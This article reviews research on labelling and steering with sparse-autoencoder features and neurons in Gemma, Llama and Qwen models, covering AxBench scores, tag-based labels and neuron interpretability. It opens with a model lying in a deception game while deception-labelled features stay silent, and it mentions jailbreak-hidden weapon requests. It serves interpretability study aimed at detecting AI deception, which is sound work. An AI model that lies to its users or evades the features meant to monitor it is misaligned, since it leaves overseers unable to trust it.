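Four features labelled as deception-related stayed mostly inactive while Gemma lied in *The Secret Agenda*. The fault could lie with Neuronpedia's labels or with the features themselves, and experiments on everyday topics suggest that both are often a problem. Features that researchers chose and labelled using human-tagged text steered a model much better than random features with Neuronpedia's labels, but part of the gain came from choosing better features. Some researchers now argue that SAE features are the wrong units to label, and that a model's own neurons are easier to understand than people thought.

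### Four explanations

Suppose that a feature labeled "betrayal" doesn't fire on a story in which someone betrays a friend, or that steering with it has no effect on such stories.

The label may be wrong. The labeling model was given a few passages, and if most came from spy novels, the feature may respond to spies rather than to betrayal. In that case it should fire on a spy who betrays no one, and a new label would solve the problem.

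A label can also correctly describe what makes a feature fire but not how the feature affects the model's output. A feature labelled "betrayal" might fire on betrayals but push the model toward words about revenge, because revenge often follows betrayal in stories. Someone who steered with it would not get what the label led them to expect, even though the label fits every passage on the feature's page.

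Another possibility is that the model spreads the concept over many features, such as separate ones for adultery, treason and broken promises. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports some evidence for this. Across several steering methods and tasks, choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best results. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a probe for the target behavior tended to steer about equally well, so adding related features can help.

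Finally, the dictionary may lack the concept. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates how much worse a model predicts text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations at one layer. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq points out that an SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the prediction error only slightly. The estimate is a rough extrapolation, and Neel Nanda, who worked on Gemma Scope, replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting prediction error into computing power.

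Probes can help separate these explanations. Suppose a probe on the raw activations detects betrayal but no single feature does. If 20 features together detect it, the concept is probably spread across several features. If even all the features in the dictionary together fail, the concept is probably missing from the dictionary. Google DeepMind's results for harmful requests showed signs of both problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives in this way, because several explanations can fit the same data.

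### AxBench

The best-known bad result for SAE steering comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took features for Gemma 2 and their labels from Neuronpedia, then had the steered model follow ordinary instructions, such as writing a poem. A steered reply was supposed to bring in the concept in the feature's label. A language model gave each reply a grade of 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities:

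- Concept: does the reply naturally include the concept?
- Fluency: is it correct English?
- Instruction: does it do what the user asked?

The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A model therefore can't score well by repeating "baseball" fifty times, or by writing a good poem about something else.

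Averaged over the models and layers tested, SAE steering scored 0.165. Prompting, which just asks the model to include the concept, scored 0.894. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept, scored 0.615. The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six steered replies scored zero, having failed completely on one or more of the three grades.

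The *AxBench* comparison penalizes SAE steering, but not the other methods, for wrong labels. If a feature is labelled "baseball" but is really about cricket, steering produces cricket and gets a 0 for the concept, while prompting with the word "baseball" still produces baseball. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that label quality is partly to blame for the result. *AxBench* therefore tested each feature together with its label, as a visitor to Neuronpedia would use them, and its results can't show which of the two failed.

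### What makes a feature fire and what it promotes

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured a feature's input and output sides separately. Their input score, computed from activations stored on Neuronpedia, is the share of the tokens that activate a feature most strongly that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most.

The output score comes from a small steering experiment. The model reads the words "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly. The score depends on whichever of the 20 promoted tokens now ranks highest as the next token:

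P = (1 − r / N) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank and N is the size of the model's vocabulary. For any token near the top of the ranking, the part in brackets is almost 1, so the score is roughly the gain in probability.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random Gemma Scope features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, and the pattern reversed in the last third.

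Feature 9508 at layer 8, for example, fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, but at high strength the model repeated "school", as it might after the word "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

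Steering with the few features that scored high on both sides had odd effects. One promotes "contact" but made the model write "lenses". Similarly, a feature that fires on the word "moral" might make a model write "compass" or "support". So the match between the two sides of feature 3614 doesn't make it a good choice for steering.

The table shows scores on *AxBench* tasks for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The last four rows come from Arad and colleagues, who repeated the SAE experiment and then discarded features with low output scores. The ReFT-r1 method learns one direction per concept from examples.

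| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Concept vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeat without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeat, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Repeat, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Repeat, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

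Arad and colleagues describe the filter as a two- to threefold improvement, comparing their best scores with the original ones. But their repeat without the filter already scored much better than the original, which they suggest could be due to a different sample of instructions or unstable grading. Compared with that repeat, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

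The filter removes features that steer badly but doesn't improve any feature. In the random sample, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. If someone's only "betrayal" feature is among those removed, they have no feature left for steering that concept.

The output score may also be a poor guide to moral features, because features score highly by making the model write particular words. Arditi and Chen's "misaligned persona" features had their largest effects on Llama's choices in roughly the first third of the model. At that depth in Gemma, output scores were near zero. The models differ, but a filter based on output scores could well discard features that change what a model chooses to do.

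### Labels from human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the *AxBench* grading but changed where the labels came from. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as sports, cooking, law and politics, where people tag their questions by topic. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted that a post had the tag.

They counted a feature as predicting a post's tag if the share of the post's tokens on which it fired was above a threshold. A baseball feature might fire on 12% of the tokens in a post about pitching and on none in a post about chess. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the one that worked best for each feature and tag.

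The usual way to score such predictions is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature catches, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. F1 depends on how common a tag is, so scores for rare and common tags aren't comparable. The calibrated version gives false alarms a weight w that corrects for this:

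calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀) π / (π₀ (1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is an assumed share used for every tag. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, so the result estimates what a feature's F1 would be if one post in 1,000 had the tag.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "perjury", which makes w about 10. At a low threshold, a feature catches 80 of them with 20 false alarms. At a higher threshold, it catches 40 with 2 false alarms. Ordinary F1 is 0.80 at the low threshold and 0.56 at the higher one. Calibrated F1 counts each false alarm about ten times, so it rises from 0.42 at the low threshold to 0.50 at the higher one.

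Jørgensen and Hansen think this strict setting works because people leave out tags for secondary topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without a "Europe" tag. A high threshold limits matches to posts that focus on a topic.

They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions, chose the best strength using some of the replies, and scored it on the others. They report that Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features.

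Jørgensen and Hansen tested the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. With tags from several of the forums, steering did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench* (around 0.6), but worse than prompting. When they steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with the original low scores for SAE features, which were below 0.2.

On the concept grade alone, steering with the chosen features scored almost as high as prompting. Most of the remaining shortfall must therefore come from fluency and following instructions. In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen amplified an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. Gemma answered correctly, then warned against drinking too much. That reply scored 1.5, but others strayed completely from the question, and they call steering a form of controlled damage.

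The grader made mistakes too. Under an ornithology feature, Gemma described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, yet the grader scored the reply 0 on whether it included the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave higher scores than the grader on some measures, but there was no clear sign that the grader favored one method over another.

### Where the improvement came from

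The new method changed the labels, features and strengths together. It also used sparser dictionaries than the random sample, because Neuronpedia had labeled only denser ones. Sparsity doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Jørgensen and Hansen found that it had little effect on steering.

Some of the improvement came from having simpler labels, which would help any method. Prompting doesn't use features, yet Gemma also scored higher when Jørgensen and Hansen prompted it with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. "Baseball" is easier to work into a poem than "concepts related to scoring and evaluation criteria". But simpler labels can't explain all of the improvement, because steering gained more than prompting did on the concept grade.

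The choice of features also mattered. Jørgensen and Hansen compared features selected by their method with random features, using Neuronpedia's original labels for both. The selected features still steered better, so new labels can't account for that part of the gain. The selected features may have a stronger effect on the output, or Neuronpedia's labels may be more accurate for them, since a feature that closely tracks a popular topic is easy to describe.

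The output-score filter accounted for only a modest part. That fits the table above, where a threshold of 0.001 raised the score by 0.08 at one layer and 0.03 at the other.

Jørgensen and Hansen did not measure the effect of choosing each feature's strength separately, and that effect could be large. Ronge and colleagues found that even a small change in strength can alter the output. If every feature were set to the same strength, many would either have no noticeable effect or ruin the reply.

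The results show that good features exist for many topics, but the 50 best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features are not typical. Tuning alone seems unlikely to explain the success, since Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and steering also improved at layer 17. However, they did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to steer with its moral features.

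### From baseball to betrayal

None of the 11 forums is about ethics, but the labeling method could work for moral concepts. Someone could replace the Stack Exchange posts with the Reddit posts that Yu and colleagues used, which people had labeled by moral foundation, and look for features that predict each foundation. This would be a better check than reading a handful of top passages, because calibrated F1 drops when a feature misses cases. A "betrayal" feature that fired on only a few kinds of betrayal would get a low score.

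The 5% threshold would need to change. It works for baseball because a post about baseball mentions the sport throughout. But a lie can depend on a single word, and a feature that fired only on that word would be active on 0.5% of a 200-token post. Using the feature's strongest activation in each post would avoid this problem.

A harder problem is that a tag describes a post's topic. Most posts tagged "fraud" are honest questions about fraud. A feature that matched the tag well might fire on legal advice and stay inactive on a real scam email. Finding a feature for dishonesty would require texts labeled by whether the writer was being dishonest.

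Successful steering also shows less for moral concepts than for topics like baseball. Steering toward baseball has worked if the reply mentions baseball, but a reply could get full marks for the concept "ethics" while recommending something dishonest. A moral version of *AxBench* would have to grade the advice itself.

### The case for neurons

SAE features may also be hard to label because they are the wrong units. Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project behind Neuronpedia's older labeling method, recalls that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

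Cammarata, now at Goodfire, has changed position. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated from preliminary checks of Qwen3 32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole.) Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one considers a single job.

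Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because people check just the text that comes before the point where they fire. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires in places unrelated to the ship, but in many of them the next word is "boat". A tool that looks only at the preceding text would miss this. Other neurons start responding to related text during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. If most neurons are like this, training an SAE to untangle them replaces understandable parts of the model with an approximation.

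Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more measurements, on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations considered raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and described them. Using a neuron's description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and could write text that made it fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Replacing the activations of switched-off neurons with ones predicted from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

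Others reached similar conclusions. Arora and Wu, who had also worked on *AxBench*, found with colleagues in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do. They used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

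Shone and Dunlap also give an example of a label that describes when a neuron fires but not what it does to the output. A neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the subject is a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The passages have almost nothing in common, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John", though that one word is enough to describe its effect on the output.

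These results don't show that neurons are better units than SAE features. The 95% accuracy comes from comparing passages that activate a neuron with random text, the same easy comparison that inflates Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores. The descriptions also took much more work to produce than a label that GPT-4o-mini writes after reading a few passages. SAE features might look far more coherent if agents ran experiments on them too, in which case Goodfire's results are partly due to the way it wrote its descriptions.

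### Which text, and how many neurons?

In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that Goodfire's results depend on the text it used. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so an explanation should hold on unusual text as well as familiar text. testingthewaters asks for tests on jailbreaks and malicious prompts, nonsense, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

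The jailbreak test matters most for harm features. A neuron might have one clear function on ordinary web pages and a different one when a user hides a request for a weapon inside a play. The same is true of SAE features.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) also partly challenges the claim that models use few neurons. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied sends each token to a few of its many "experts" (separate groups of neurons), while one shared expert processes every token. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert intact. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under this rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%, still higher than the 7.8% in Goodfire's paper.

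inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

These figures measure how many neurons matter, not how easy each one is to describe. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of Cammarata's 90% claim. The numbers still matter to anyone trying to find out why a model lied. In the largest Gemma 3 model, thousands of neurons per layer contribute to each token, while only about ten features are active on a typical token in the sparse dictionaries that Jørgensen and Hansen used. SAEs give people a much shorter list to read, but they leave things out.

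### What neurons would mean for Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia started with neurons and already lists "MLP Neurons" among its releases. If researchers returned to neurons, however, most of the site's labels would describe units that fewer researchers used. Neuronpedia has also added tools that could help with neurons, including a "Jacobian Lens", which is probably the method that Shone and Dunlap call the J-lens and use to read what a neuron adds to the output.

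Visitors to Neuronpedia can also browse ReFT-r1 directions for layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, according to the site's *AxBench* page. Researchers trained each of these directions for a concept they had chosen in advance, instead of taking it from an SAE or a single neuron, so no one had to guess a label afterward. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels. Someone who wanted a direction for betrayal would have to supply examples of it.

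Labels for neurons need checking too. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a separate public website, covers all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3 8B. It records the model's answers to "Who are you?" with each neuron pushed up and then down. The model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as "a smallpox virus," in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%.

The library is more informative than a shared steering link because it includes the number of pushes that produced no persona. But it uses a single prompt, and about a third of the replies to strong pushes change when the same prompts run in different batches. Of 580 clear personas rerun in three batch arrangements, 536 reproduced. Claude Haiku wrote the labels from the replies, and no human has checked them.
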